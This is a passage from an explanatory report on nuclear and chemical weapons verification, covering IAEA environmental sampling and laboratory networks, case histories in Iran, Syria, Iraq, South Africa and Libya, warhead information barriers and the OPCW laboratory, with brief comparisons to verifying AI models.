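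Particles are still hard to date, which matters in disputes because a government can often claim that a particle dates from before its commitments took effect. Analysts can estimate a particle's age from the thorium-230 that forms as its uranium-234 decays, just as they use americium to date plutonium. But uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,000 years, so thorium builds up slowly. A one-micrometre particle of natural uranium contains around 700,000 atoms of uranium-234. Twenty years after purification, only about 40 of them will have become thorium, and instruments detect only some of those. Highly enriched uranium contains far more uranium-234, and a particle five times as wide has 125 times as many atoms, so larger and more enriched particles are easier to date. The IAEA and several outside laboratories were still developing the technique in 2025.

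### Twenty-six laboratories

Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples that inspectors collect, but even with LG-SIMS it has capacity for no more than 20% of the environmental ones, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). In 2021 about 80% of some 470 environmental samples went to other laboratories.

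The NWAL is the set of laboratories that the IAEA has qualified to do this work. In August 2025 it included 26 laboratories from the European Commission and 13 countries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises are on the list, and some of the laboratories belong to their weapons establishments. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains the country's warheads, has analysed wipes for the agency.

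Qualifying a laboratory usually takes two to five years. A candidate needs suitable buildings and instruments, and must analyse trial samples to the IAEA's satisfaction. After that, the agency runs regular exercises in which laboratories measure the same material and compare results. It can also mix cloths carrying known particles with the real ones to test analysts without their knowledge. The OPCW grades its outside laboratories more formally.

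To test particle analysis, somebody must first make particles of known size and composition. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the agency's list of needs for January 2026, puts certified reference materials and better quality control for particle work among its 17 highest priorities for outside help.

Another of the 17 is laboratory capacity. The number of environmental samples doubled in about a decade, from roughly 300 a year to 600, while the network hardly grew. Balsley and colleagues counted 25 laboratories in 2024, and there were 26 a year later. At 600 samples a year, Seibersdorf must send at least 480 to other laboratories. By 2024 the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, and Balsley and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the limited throughput of the existing laboratories. A plutonium sample from a declared store can sometimes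 wait because the store has a camera and a seal. An undeclared workshop has neither, and its operators could empty it within a month.

Improvements depend heavily on members' voluntary contributions, so the agency cannot make them with its own money alone. A government has to decide it wants a qualified laboratory and then fund it through years of testing before the first real sample arrives.

### Iran's imported centrifuges

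In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not reported to the IAEA, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026). Inspectors first visited the plant in February 2003, and that spring they took baseline wipe samples at its pilot section before any uranium had gone into the centrifuges. The laboratories nonetheless found particles of highly enriched uranium in the samples.

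Iran had previously described its centrifuges as its own work. It now said that it had bought parts abroad through middlemen and that the particles had come with them. This was plausible but also very convenient for Iran, because if it was false, Iran had either secretly enriched uranium far beyond the needs of a power station or bought such uranium from another country.

Inspectors also wanted to sample a workshop in Tehran that belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but never handled uranium, and for months it refused to let inspectors take wipe samples. When they took some in August 2003, they saw that the building had undergone major alterations. The cloths still picked up particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

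Testing the claim about imported parts took two more years. If it was true, parts made in Iran should have been much cleaner than imported ones. The results roughly fit this, with mostly low-enriched uranium on the Iranian parts and both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on the imported ones. But this raised a new question, because dust spreading from the imported parts should have left both kinds on the Iranian ones. Certain rooms also had many particles enriched to around 36%, which were less common elsewhere.

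The agency needed to examine the same kind of equipment from a source outside Iran. Pakistan, where the scientist A. Q. Khan had run the smuggling network that supplied Iran, sent centrifuge parts to Vienna in May 2005. Inspectors wiped them, and the laboratories compared the particles with those from Iran. That September the agency reported that the results, on balance, supported the conclusion that most of the highly enriched uranium found in Iran had come from abroad.

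The case is strong evidence that the method can expose a false statement and also support a true one that sounds like an excuse. The United States had accused Iran of seeking nuclear weapons, and American laboratories were in the network, yet the published result favoured Iran on the most damaging point. Iran's secret purchases and tests were still violations, and the same month the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

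In January 2023 a routine wipe sample from the Fordow enrichment plant contained uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60%. Iran blamed brief, unintended fluctuations while it was changing how the centrifuges were connected. The agency could not tell from a few particles whether anyone had collected uranium at that level, so it also checked the plant's records and stocks. It later said it had no further questions on the matter.

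Investigations of older sites have gone less well. At Turquzabad, a warehouse area in Tehran, wipes from 2019 contained man-made uranium particles, and the agency again found signs of a clean-up. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) linked Turquzabad and two other places, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, to an organised secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The laboratories could establish that uranium had been at Turquzabad, but the agency depended on Iran to learn where it had gone, and Iran never gave an explanation that the agency considered technically credible.

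### Syria's buried reactor

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The following April the United States said the building had been a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. The Syrian government described the old one as an ordinary military installation.

Syria allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of natural uranium that had been chemically processed. Syria suggested that the particles came from the Israeli missiles. Munitions that use uranium for its density normally contain depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The agency judged Syria's explanation unlikely because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape were all inconsistent with munitions. It combined this evidence with satellite images, procurement records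 and information from other governments, and concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Syria allowed no follow-up at the site, and the case made little progress for 13 years.

In 2024 the agency took wipe samples at three other places that it believed had served the reactor. At one, it found many man-made particles of natural uranium. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step in making fuel, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Its successors said they had no information to explain the particles, and in June 2025 they let inspectors return there for more samples, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel* reported.

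In July 2026, Syria told the agency about an undeclared site. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). At Dair Alzour itself, digging uncovered a cooling system that matched a reactor's. The agency confirmed that the building had been an unfinished gas-cooled graphite reactor and that Syria had also had a plant for making its fuel. The board closed the case on 9 September 2026 (Qatar News Agency, 2026, *IAEA Board Ends Syria's "Non-Compliance" Case*). At the time of the report, results were still pending for wipe samples from two other locations where inspectors had seen no nuclear material.

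Safeguards investigators rarely learn afterwards whether they were right, but in this case they did. The particles had been good evidence for 18 years, since the reactor would have used natural uranium as fuel. But they could not show how much uranium there was, because several grains of dust are consistent with either a few kilograms or 73 tonnes. Investigators could establish the amount only after the government changed.

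### Could a weapon state bend the results?

The nuclear-weapon states have strong opinions about which countries are cheating, and their laboratories produce much of the evidence. A laboratory could falsely report a particle to incriminate an enemy, omit one to protect an ally, or delay a result that would embarrass its government.

The first protection is a code that replaces the sample's identity, so that analysts do not know where a cloth came from and cannot tell whom a false result would hurt. This works well for routine samples but less well in a famous dispute, because a laboratory that gets an urgent batch a few weeks after inspectors visited a well-known site can guess its origin. The dust itself may also reveal the origin if the laboratory's government already has intelligence on what a certain plant produces. An AI verifier could find it even harder to disguise its samples, since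 a model's answers often reveal which company made it.

The agency can also send cloths from the same area to laboratories in different countries. An American laboratory that wanted to frame Iran would then need a Russian or Brazilian one to report the same false finding. But genuine results can also differ, because two cloths wiped on the same shelf do not pick up identical dust, and one may hold the only relevant particle. If one laboratory finds highly enriched uranium and the other finds none, the agency cannot assume that either is lying, and has to examine more cloths or return to the site. The OPCW can compare results more easily when it divides a well-mixed liquid, because each portion has nearly the same composition.

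Duplication also uses up scarce capacity. Sending each of 600 samples to two laboratories would require 1,200 analyses a year from a network that is already late with its work, so the agency has to reserve duplicate analysis for the most important samples.

The in-house laboratory makes cheating risky even when it checks only some of the work. If Seibersdorf re-examined a random 20% of the samples and could always recognise a false result, a laboratory that falsified one sample would have an 80% chance of escaping detection. A laboratory that falsified ten would have only about an 11% chance (0.8^10). Real checks are less reliable, and Seibersdorf's 20% also has to cover its own share of fresh samples. But the agency need not choose at random. It can keep the most sensitive samples for itself, which LG-SIMS made far more practical.

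Together these protections answer the charge of fabrication fairly well. The network's results helped Iran's case on the imported centrifuges, and excavation later supported its findings on Syria. Neither case proves that no laboratory ever skewed a result, but a politically controlled network would probably have done worse on both.

These procedures do much less to reduce the agency's dependence on governments. Coding samples cannot stop a government from closing its laboratory or cutting its budget, and the five weapon states also supply experts, equipment and reference materials through their support programmes. If several large members withdrew at once, Seibersdorf could not absorb the work, and replacements would need years to qualify. Laboratory procedures also don't affect where inspectors look. The United States identified the building at Dair Alzour as a reactor before inspectors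 had taken a single wipe there, and a government with good intelligence can direct the agency's attention to its enemies without touching a sample. The best remedy for dependence on governments' laboratories and support is a larger network with more members outside the weapon states, which the agency is already seeking. Governments' influence over where inspectors look is partly offset because the agency buys its own satellite images and does not have to rely on governments for them.

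### Iran after June 2025

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the bombing of June 2025. That November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. A second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026 and stopped nearly all their work again.

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reported that the agency had been able to inspect only the power station at Bushehr, which the bombing had left intact. According to Murphy, Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the quarter before the board met in November. Inspectors can check reactor fuel there, but they cannot learn from it what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

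Just before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At that level, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the stock could supply about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of the stock. Inspectors have since lost what they call continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from measurements, seals and cameras that lets them rely on an earlier count. To restore it, they would have to find the uranium and measure it again.

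Commercial satellite pictures have partly filled the gap. Early in 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The pictures could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and the agency asked to go in and check. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, as PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. The agency holds that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

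Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

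## IAEA staff and the weapons specialists it borrowed

A laboratory can analyse only what inspectors bring back, so inspectors need to recognise what they see. The IAEA trains its staff to audit nuclear material and employs very few people who have worked on nuclear weapons. When it had to investigate weapons programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Libya, it relied on specialists from countries that have nuclear weapons.

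The agency hires ordinary inspectors in groups. One IAEA vacancy notice covered posts in all three of its inspection divisions and its Iran office, with training for the next intake due to start early in 2025. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course of ten modules. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that 11 inspectors had completed the course in the year to June and another 11 had started it in March. Over the same year the safeguards department ran 78 training sessions for its staff, 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear facilities. New inspectors have practised verifying fresh fuel at the Dukovany power station in the Czech Republic, for example.

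The IAEA has difficulty finding suitable staff. Its *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* (2026) aims to increase the number of qualified candidates from developing countries, either for the agency or for their own nuclear authorities. Since 1983, 191 people from 75 states have taken part in such traineeships.

Most professional staff at the IAEA have to leave within seven years, and the OPCW also has a seven-year limit. IAEA inspectors used to be exempt because they are expensive to train, but Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) write in *IAEA Safeguards* that the agency had applied the limit to them too over the previous decade. The argument for turnover is that it stops people from coasting until retirement and blocking promotions, but an inspector spends six months of those seven years on the introductory course alone and then needs years of practice. Rockwood and colleagues also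 worry that the limit weakens independence from national interests, presumably because an inspector who will soon need a job at home has a reason not to offend the government there. They suggest moving people within the agency or giving them sabbaticals instead.

Governments also have some control over which inspectors they receive, because a state has to accept inspectors before they can work there. According to Rockwood and colleagues, about a quarter of states in 2017 had accepted only a limited number of inspectors or none.

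### What governments provide

Twenty-three states and the European Commission run support programmes for IAEA safeguards. In mid-2025 these covered 281 tasks, more than 60 of them in training. Governments open their nuclear plants for practice inspections, develop instruments and supply reference materials. They also pay the salaries of "cost-free experts" who work at the agency. According to the IAEA, its regular budget covers inspections and inspectors' travel, while training, equipment and software increasingly depend on outside help.

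This gives the agency rare skills and facilities that it could never afford. Building a nuclear power station to train 11 people a year would make no sense. But the agency's need for outside money has grown. The *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a list of work for which the IAEA wanted support, puts the unfunded part of its verification programme at 69.1 million euros for those two years, up from 45.7 million in 2018–2019. The training section warned that it could not meet the staff's needs without government-funded posts and access to plants. Training therefore depends on governments much as laboratory work does.

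Experts lent to the IAEA also learn things their governments would like to know. Lee Gossick, a senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, once told the commission in a memo that two of its experts would help the IAEA evaluate its own safeguards. He wrote that they would have a "privileged position" in a highly sensitive area in which the commission had "considerable interest". He also discussed how the commission's staff could get more information about how safeguards were working.

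The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency or to disclose its confidential information. The agency also shares this information only with those who need it, and keeps its most sensitive files on computers with no internet connection. These rules make improper disclosure harder, but an expert who goes home after two years still knows the weaknesses in the agency's methods.

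### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to enforce the order, and gave the nuclear part of the work to the IAEA. The agency formed an Action Team outside its ordinary safeguards department. The team could go anywhere in Iraq and question anyone.

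Robert Kelley, a weapons engineer from the US laboratory at Los Alamos, became one of the team's deputy leaders in 1992. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes two groups of inspectors. The first, safeguards staff, traced the nuclear material Iraq had declared before the war and measured tonnes more that it had not declared. The second came from the nuclear laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few countries, above all the United States. Nearly all the Americans came from intelligence units of the Department of Energy, which runs the US weapons laboratories, and were trained in both intelligence analysis and weapons technology.

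The IAEA needed outside specialists in its search for Iraq's enrichment plants. Iraq had worked on centrifuges and on electromagnetic separation, an older method that uses large magnets. The agency had no centrifuge specialists, so Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States supplied them. These specialists had followed Iraq's purchases for several years and came looking for particular machines by serial number. Kelley says American experts and satellite images made the first discoveries of the electromagnetic programme possible, and thinks the team would almost certainly have missed the enrichment plants without outside help. Kelley is praising close colleagues, but the agency's pre-war inspections had indeed missed the programme.

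Specialists were also important for finding documents. In September 1991 the team raided two office buildings that US intelligence had identified. At the first, Iraqi officials took back the papers the inspectors had seized. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand anything over, and a stand-off in the car park lasted several days. The team got out two progress reports that explicitly described the weapons programme and guided inspections for years. The team needed people who could read Arabic and knew what records a weapons programme would produce to pick these reports out of thousands of pages in a few hours.

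Expertise helped the team to reject false leads too. In 1992 it received a report that Iraq had made highly enriched uranium and buried it in graveyards. Technical evidence indicated that Iraq had never mastered production, and inspectors had already accounted for the highly enriched uranium it had imported. Digging up graves would have caused outrage and almost certainly found nothing. When people suspected that a dam near Mosul concealed nuclear construction, the team borrowed a US government dam engineer, who found nothing suspicious. French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of an alleged underground reactor and also found nothing.

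The borrowed specialists also had weaknesses. Kelley and the other inspectors who took the first environmental samples had no training in sampling. They collected a lot of soil around explosives test sites, but the samples were useless because ordinary soil contains uranium. The team feared that its mandate might end within months, so it also destroyed centrifuge parts before anyone had studied them properly and lost evidence of how far Iraq's designs had advanced.

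Kelley estimates that the inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. By the end of 1992 the team had destroyed most of Iraq's nuclear facilities and had accounted for its highly enriched material. When inspectors returned in late 2002, they found no sign that Iraq had restarted the programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its own investigators later confirmed nearly all of the team's findings. But in 2014, two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, Iraq reported some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds in Mosul.

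### South Africa in 1993

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It did not have to explain why it had made the uranium, but the IAEA had to check that it had declared all of it. Ordinary safeguards staff did most of this work. Team members recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, that they went through thousands of daily records from the enrichment plant and reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators. The FBI and agencies from other countries tested samples of the paper and ink and confirmed their age. An early calculation had suggested that some uranium-235 might be missing, but further work on the records greatly reduced the gap, and the IAEA judged that the declared stock matched what the plant could have produced.

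On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. It had completed six devices and part of a seventh. Demetrius Perricos, the Greek safeguards official who led the IAEA's team, recalled, "We hadn't seen a nuclear weapon." *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reports that the agency therefore added weapons specialists. Kelley, who was already on the agency's payroll, did much of the weapons assessment, which took about 30 person-days in the field.

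Safeguards staff could check that the uranium from the weapons was back in the declared stock. It was harder to judge whether South Africa's account of the weapons themselves was credible, because that took knowledge that measuring uranium does not require, such as whether a workshop had the equipment to make seven bombs or twenty. As von Baeckmann and colleagues describe it, the enlarged team had to check the history of how South Africa had designed, built and taken apart the devices, and confirm that it had destroyed the parts made specially for them and that the workshops had moved to other work.

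South Africa gave the team wide access but did not let inspectors ask about foreign suppliers or the military systems that would have delivered the weapons. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and says they did not prevent the team from reaching a conclusion. At one explosives test site, the team unexpectedly found particles of highly enriched uranium, which might have suggested an undeclared experiment. The team traced them to a workshop that had handled natural and highly enriched uranium and had contaminated other equipment.

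The government was much more careful with its designs. According to Perricos, it did not want specialists from weapon states to study the drawings or photographs, but agreed to let Perricos and one colleague see the records. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, gave permission. The records were in Afrikaans, so Perricos chose a Norwegian inspector who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium and could follow the language. The two spent about four days in a vault, matching the numbers on surviving parts to the records of each bomb. Neither came from a nuclear-weapon state, so the specialists who knew the most about weapons did not see the most sensitive papers.

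Accounts of what happened to the papers differ. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say that de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March and that officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before the speech. Perricos remembers that the team, after its checks, filled large trucks with records and burned the records in the desert. These accounts can both be partly right, because the 1995 article also says that records of how South Africa dismantled the uranium parts were still available in April. Burning the records kept anyone from using them to build a bomb but also prevented later checks of the team's work.

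The IAEA found no indication that South Africa's uranium inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme remained. Its inspectors monitored some of the old machine tools until 2004. In 2010 the IAEA gave its highest level of assurance, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use.

Much of the evidence behind this judgement has since disappeared. Perricos gave the team's notes to Blix, who had them put in a safe. Perricos does not know what happened to them after that. Kelley says that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa, and that it found some of them in 2008 and shredded them. Most of the inspectors had retired by then, so a future team would have to learn the job almost from scratch.

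### Drawings that the agency refused to keep

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 and revealed that it had a set of bomb drawings from Pakistan. Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague who led the Iraq team, had one day to examine the drawings for the IAEA. They used them to work out what equipment Libya would have needed, then visited about 20 places to look for it. They found no sign that Libya had tried to build the bomb.

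The two engineers could say publicly only that the drawings were consistent with a nuclear weapon. Their own countries' secrecy laws barred them from confirming or denying that the design would work. They also could not explain their reasoning, so others had to take their vague conclusion on trust.

The IAEA did not want to keep the drawings because it had no security procedures for them. The drawings went to secure stores in the United States and Britain but legally remained the agency's property. IAEA employees have no formal security vetting, and Kelley thinks the agency needs a reserve of specialists whose governments have already cleared them to see weapon designs. Under the NPT, those specialists would have to come from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

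States with nuclear weapons can also be careless with weapons information. Iraq's full declaration ran to hundreds of pages, and the IAEA released the complete text only to the five permanent members of the Security Council. A US Army office later put part of a draft on a public website, and the IAEA asked the United States to take it down because it contained sensitive information about bomb design.

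### Intelligence links and national bias

Iraq had good reasons to suspect that the Action Team was working for Washington. From 1992, one of its two deputy leaders was always an employee of a US national laboratory. Inspectors stopped in Bahrain on the way in for briefings by Western intelligence officers, and reported back to them on the way out. Some of the Americans and Britons received more detailed instructions than their colleagues. About 90% of the inspectors on the September 1991 raids were American. Kelley cites a *Los Angeles Times* report from that October in which the UN conceded that inspectors had passed Iraqi nuclear data to Washington. He also says that early American management of the inspections was heavy-handed and annoyed the team itself.

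Information also leaked to Iraq. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan in 1995, UNSCOM brought an interpreter to the interview. The defector saw the interpreter, said "He works for me!" and demanded that he leave.

In the arrangement's defence, the inspectors would have found far less without American intelligence. The United States also offered a search team with its own aircraft and several hundred people on call, but the team did not go to Iraq, partly because an all-American operation would have had no credibility. The best evidence against simple bias comes from 2003, when the Bush administration wanted proof that Iraq had revived its programme, and a team full of people with ties to American laboratories reported that there was none. The early intelligence links may still have done harm, because if Iraq believed that inspectors were choosing targets for American bombers,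 it had another reason to hide things from them.

The agency changed its approach after Iraq. It staffed the South African visits almost entirely with its own employees and kept the reports in Vienna. In Libya it paired an American with a French engineer so that no single country made the judgement. This greater independence had a drawback, because the agency lost the South African reports it had kept to itself. In Iraq the team had routinely sent its findings to New York and to the five permanent members, and those records have survived.

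### May the IAEA investigate weapon design?

The agency had special permission in all three cases. The Security Council had authorised the inspections in Iraq, while South Africa and Libya invited inspectors in. Some states dispute that an ordinary safeguards agreement gives the agency the right to investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material.

If the IAEA learns that a university is testing explosives in a way that would be useful for a nuclear bomb, but has no evidence of uranium there, sceptics say it should stay away because safeguards concern nuclear material. They often cite a 2005 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, who said that its authority over such work was limited "absent some nexus linking the activity to nuclear material".

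Rockwood and colleagues reply that the agreements contain no such condition. An agreement allows the agency to request access to further information or places if what it has is not adequate for its responsibilities. These include verifying that a state has declared all its nuclear material, and the agency has good reason to doubt this if the state is secretly designing a bomb. They think ElBaradei was describing politics, because the agency's board is divided and is more likely to support a demand for access if the evidence points to nuclear material. Laura Rockwood spent many years as an IAEA lawyer and so has an interest in a broad view of its powers, but the wording of the agreements supports the argument. There is also a practical reason for this view, since inspectors who had to wait for evidence of uranium might arrive when the bomb was nearly finished.

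In practice the power is weak because the agency rarely uses it. It has formally invoked this right for undeclared places only once, in 1993, when it unsuccessfully demanded to see North Korea's waste sites. Kelley thinks the agency has in effect given up the right by leaving it unused. Many states have since accepted the 1997 protocol, which offers a less confrontational but limited route. At an undeclared place chosen by the agency, inspectors first take environmental samples, and they may look around and use other instruments only if the samples don't settle the question. A wipe from a laboratory that has handled only explosives would contain no uranium, so the inspection would then depend on what the inspectors could recognise by eye.

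In Libya's missile factories, Kelley and the French engineer found specialised furnaces that could have been adapted to melt uranium. The IAEA put the factories on its inspection list, but its safeguards department soon removed them because they handled no nuclear material. The agency had also missed a Malaysian company making centrifuge parts for Libya, because the company had no uranium either. Clearer legal authority would not have prevented these omissions, because the staff were trained to look for uranium and plutonium.

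### Checking a warhead without seeing it

If nuclear-armed states ever agreed to dismantle warheads under international inspection, IAEA inspectors would have the object in front of them but would not be allowed to learn much about it. Even an ordinary measurement of the plutonium's mass and isotopes could reveal something about the warhead's design. An information barrier is equipment that gives inspectors an agreed answer about an object while hiding the secret data behind that answer.

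In a simple one, the host country brings out a closed container that it says holds plutonium from a weapon. Detectors measure the radiation that comes through the walls, and a computer in a shielded box compares the measurements with limits that both sides have agreed on. The computer might check whether plutonium is present, whether its isotopes are in the range typical of weapons, and whether there is more than a certain amount. A green light comes on if the object passes and a red one if it fails. The computer then erases the data.

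The limits have to stay fixed. If inspectors could pick a new mass limit for each measurement, every answer would halve the range of possible masses. Ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width, so the lights would reveal nearly as much as a display of the mass in grams.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency verify plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Engineers built and tested several information barriers. In 2002 the three parties declared the work a success and ended it, but neither country ever put it into practice. According to Kelley, Russia and the United States might have accepted the remaining loopholes between themselves under controlled conditions, but they judged the risk too great with inspectors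 from states without nuclear weapons, which might learn how to make them.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, with Norway contributing the view of a country without nuclear weapons. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, so Norwegians played hosts from an imaginary nuclear-armed state and Britons played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so no real secret was at risk. The inspectors used seals, cameras and radiation measurements to track it through a simulated dismantlement. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians acted as inspectors at a British site and practised working under the restrictions of a real weapons establishment. The two countries also built an information barrier together.

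The exercises showed that inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could keep track of an object through its dismantlement without learning how to build a nuclear weapon. They did not solve the problem of confirming that the object was a real warhead to begin with, since seals and cameras can prove only that the container leaving a building is the one that went in. An information barrier helps only partly, because a lump of suitable plutonium could pass the test without ever having been in a bomb. The cobalt in the mock-up was also easier to identify than plutonium would have been, because it gives off strong, penetrating radiation.

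Both sides have to trust the equipment. The host worries that it will secretly store or transmit the data, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a green light whatever is in the container. The host will therefore not allow a machine supplied by the inspectors near a warhead, and the inspectors have no reason to trust the result from a machine supplied by the host. The inspectors also cannot take the machine apart after the measurement, because it might still contain secrets. An AI developer and a verifier would have the same concerns about a sealed computer that tested a secret model.

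If the two sides design the equipment together and keep it simple, each can examine every part. The inspectors can also pick machines at random. Suppose the host provides ten machines of the same design, and the inspectors use one for the measurement and take four others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged two of the ten, there is about an 11% chance that the inspectors will use a rigged machine and find nothing wrong with the four they dismantle. Rigging more or fewer machines would lower that chance. But this assumes the inspectors would recognise a rigged machine when they opened it. A few altered instructions in a chip could be very hard to find, which is a good reason to use old, simple electronics instead of the fastest computer available.

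## The OPCW laboratory and its graded tests for outside laboratories

Chemical inspectors face less secrecy than nuclear inspectors, but they still must show that a sample contains a particular chemical, perhaps only a trace in soil or blood, with evidence strong enough to withstand a government's denial. The OPCW divides this work among its inspectors, its own laboratory near The Hague, and designated laboratories around the world.

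Samples may come from chemical plants, weapons depots or the scene of an alleged attack. Inspectors can analyse some of them on the spot with portable instruments. In more serious cases, the samples go to the OPCW's laboratory, which gives them new codes and distributes them to designated laboratories. Bekiroğlu Ataş, who runs Türkiye's designated laboratory, describes this process in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (2024). According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, it does not disclose which laboratories worked on which case.

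The OPCW's laboratory prepares inspectors' equipment, helps train the inspectors who are chemists, keeps a reference database and tests the outside laboratories. It acts more as an examiner than the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf does, which measures nearly all of that agency's nuclear material samples itself.

### A new building near The Hague

The laboratory opened in 1996 in a rented building in Rijswijk. At first it mostly supported the destruction of declared weapons and routine inspections of industry. Later it had to prepare for new kinds of chemical threat and train more people from member states, and the building had no room to expand. Its replacement, the Centre for Chemistry and Technology in nearby Pijnacker-Nootdorp, opened on 12 May 2023. It houses the laboratory, the equipment store, classrooms and an indoor area where inspectors can practise.

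By the end of that month the OPCW had spent 30.5 million euros of a 33.4 million euro budget, according to a progress report (OPCW, 2023). The building cost 20.8 million and the land 2.4 million. The whole project cost less than half as much as the IAEA's ECAS project.

Voluntary contributions paid the full cost of the centre. The OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology* lists 57 countries among the donors, many of which gave 50,000 euros or less. The European Union gave 8.1 million euros, the United States 7.0 million dollars and Canada 6.6 million euros. The EU and its member states together provided 16.2 million euros, almost half the cost, according to the EEAS's *Building Resilience Against Future Chemical Weapons Threats* (2023). Together with the United States and Canada, they gave more than four-fifths of the total. China gave 30,000 dollars, and neither Russia nor Iran is on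 the list.

A government under suspicion could therefore complain that Western countries had paid for the laboratory. The test results are a fairly good answer, because the OPCW laboratory regularly gives top marks to laboratories in China, Russia and Iran.

### The reference database

The usual instrument for identifying these chemicals combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph vaporises the sample and sends it through a long, thin tube, from which different chemicals emerge at different times. As each one emerges, a beam of electrons breaks its molecules into charged fragments, and the spectrometer records their masses. The same chemical breaks up in much the same way every time, so analysts can identify it by its pattern of fragments, called a mass spectrum.

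The OPCW Central Analytical Database contains these fingerprints for chemicals relevant to the Convention. A validation group reviews updates to it and held its 62nd meeting in September 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. An analyst whose country has never owned a nerve agent can use the database to compare an unknown spectrum with one that somebody else measured. At a factory, inspectors can set their software to report only chemicals relevant to the Convention, so they do not learn the owner's trade secrets.

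Analysts who have a substance's spectrum still need the substance itself for some purposes. The most direct way to check that their instrument would detect a trace of it in mud or blood is to add a known trace to a sample and look for it.

It is unclear how much nerve agent or mustard gas, if any, the OPCW's laboratory holds for this purpose, because neither the OPCW's progress report nor its description of the new centre gives an inventory. The progress report mentions "toxic chemical training for inspectors" among the first activities at the centre, which suggests that some toxic chemicals were there, but it does not establish which ones or whether the laboratory stores them.

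Tests require only small amounts of each chemical. If an organiser adds a chemical to 10-gram samples at ten parts per million, each sample contains a tenth of a milligram, and a set for 32 laboratories takes about 3 milligrams. The OPCW also does not need to hold the chemicals itself. In its tenth test of biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, two of the four chemicals to be found were Novichok nerve agents, and a French defence laboratory helped prepare the samples (OPCW, 2025).

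### The 58th environmental test

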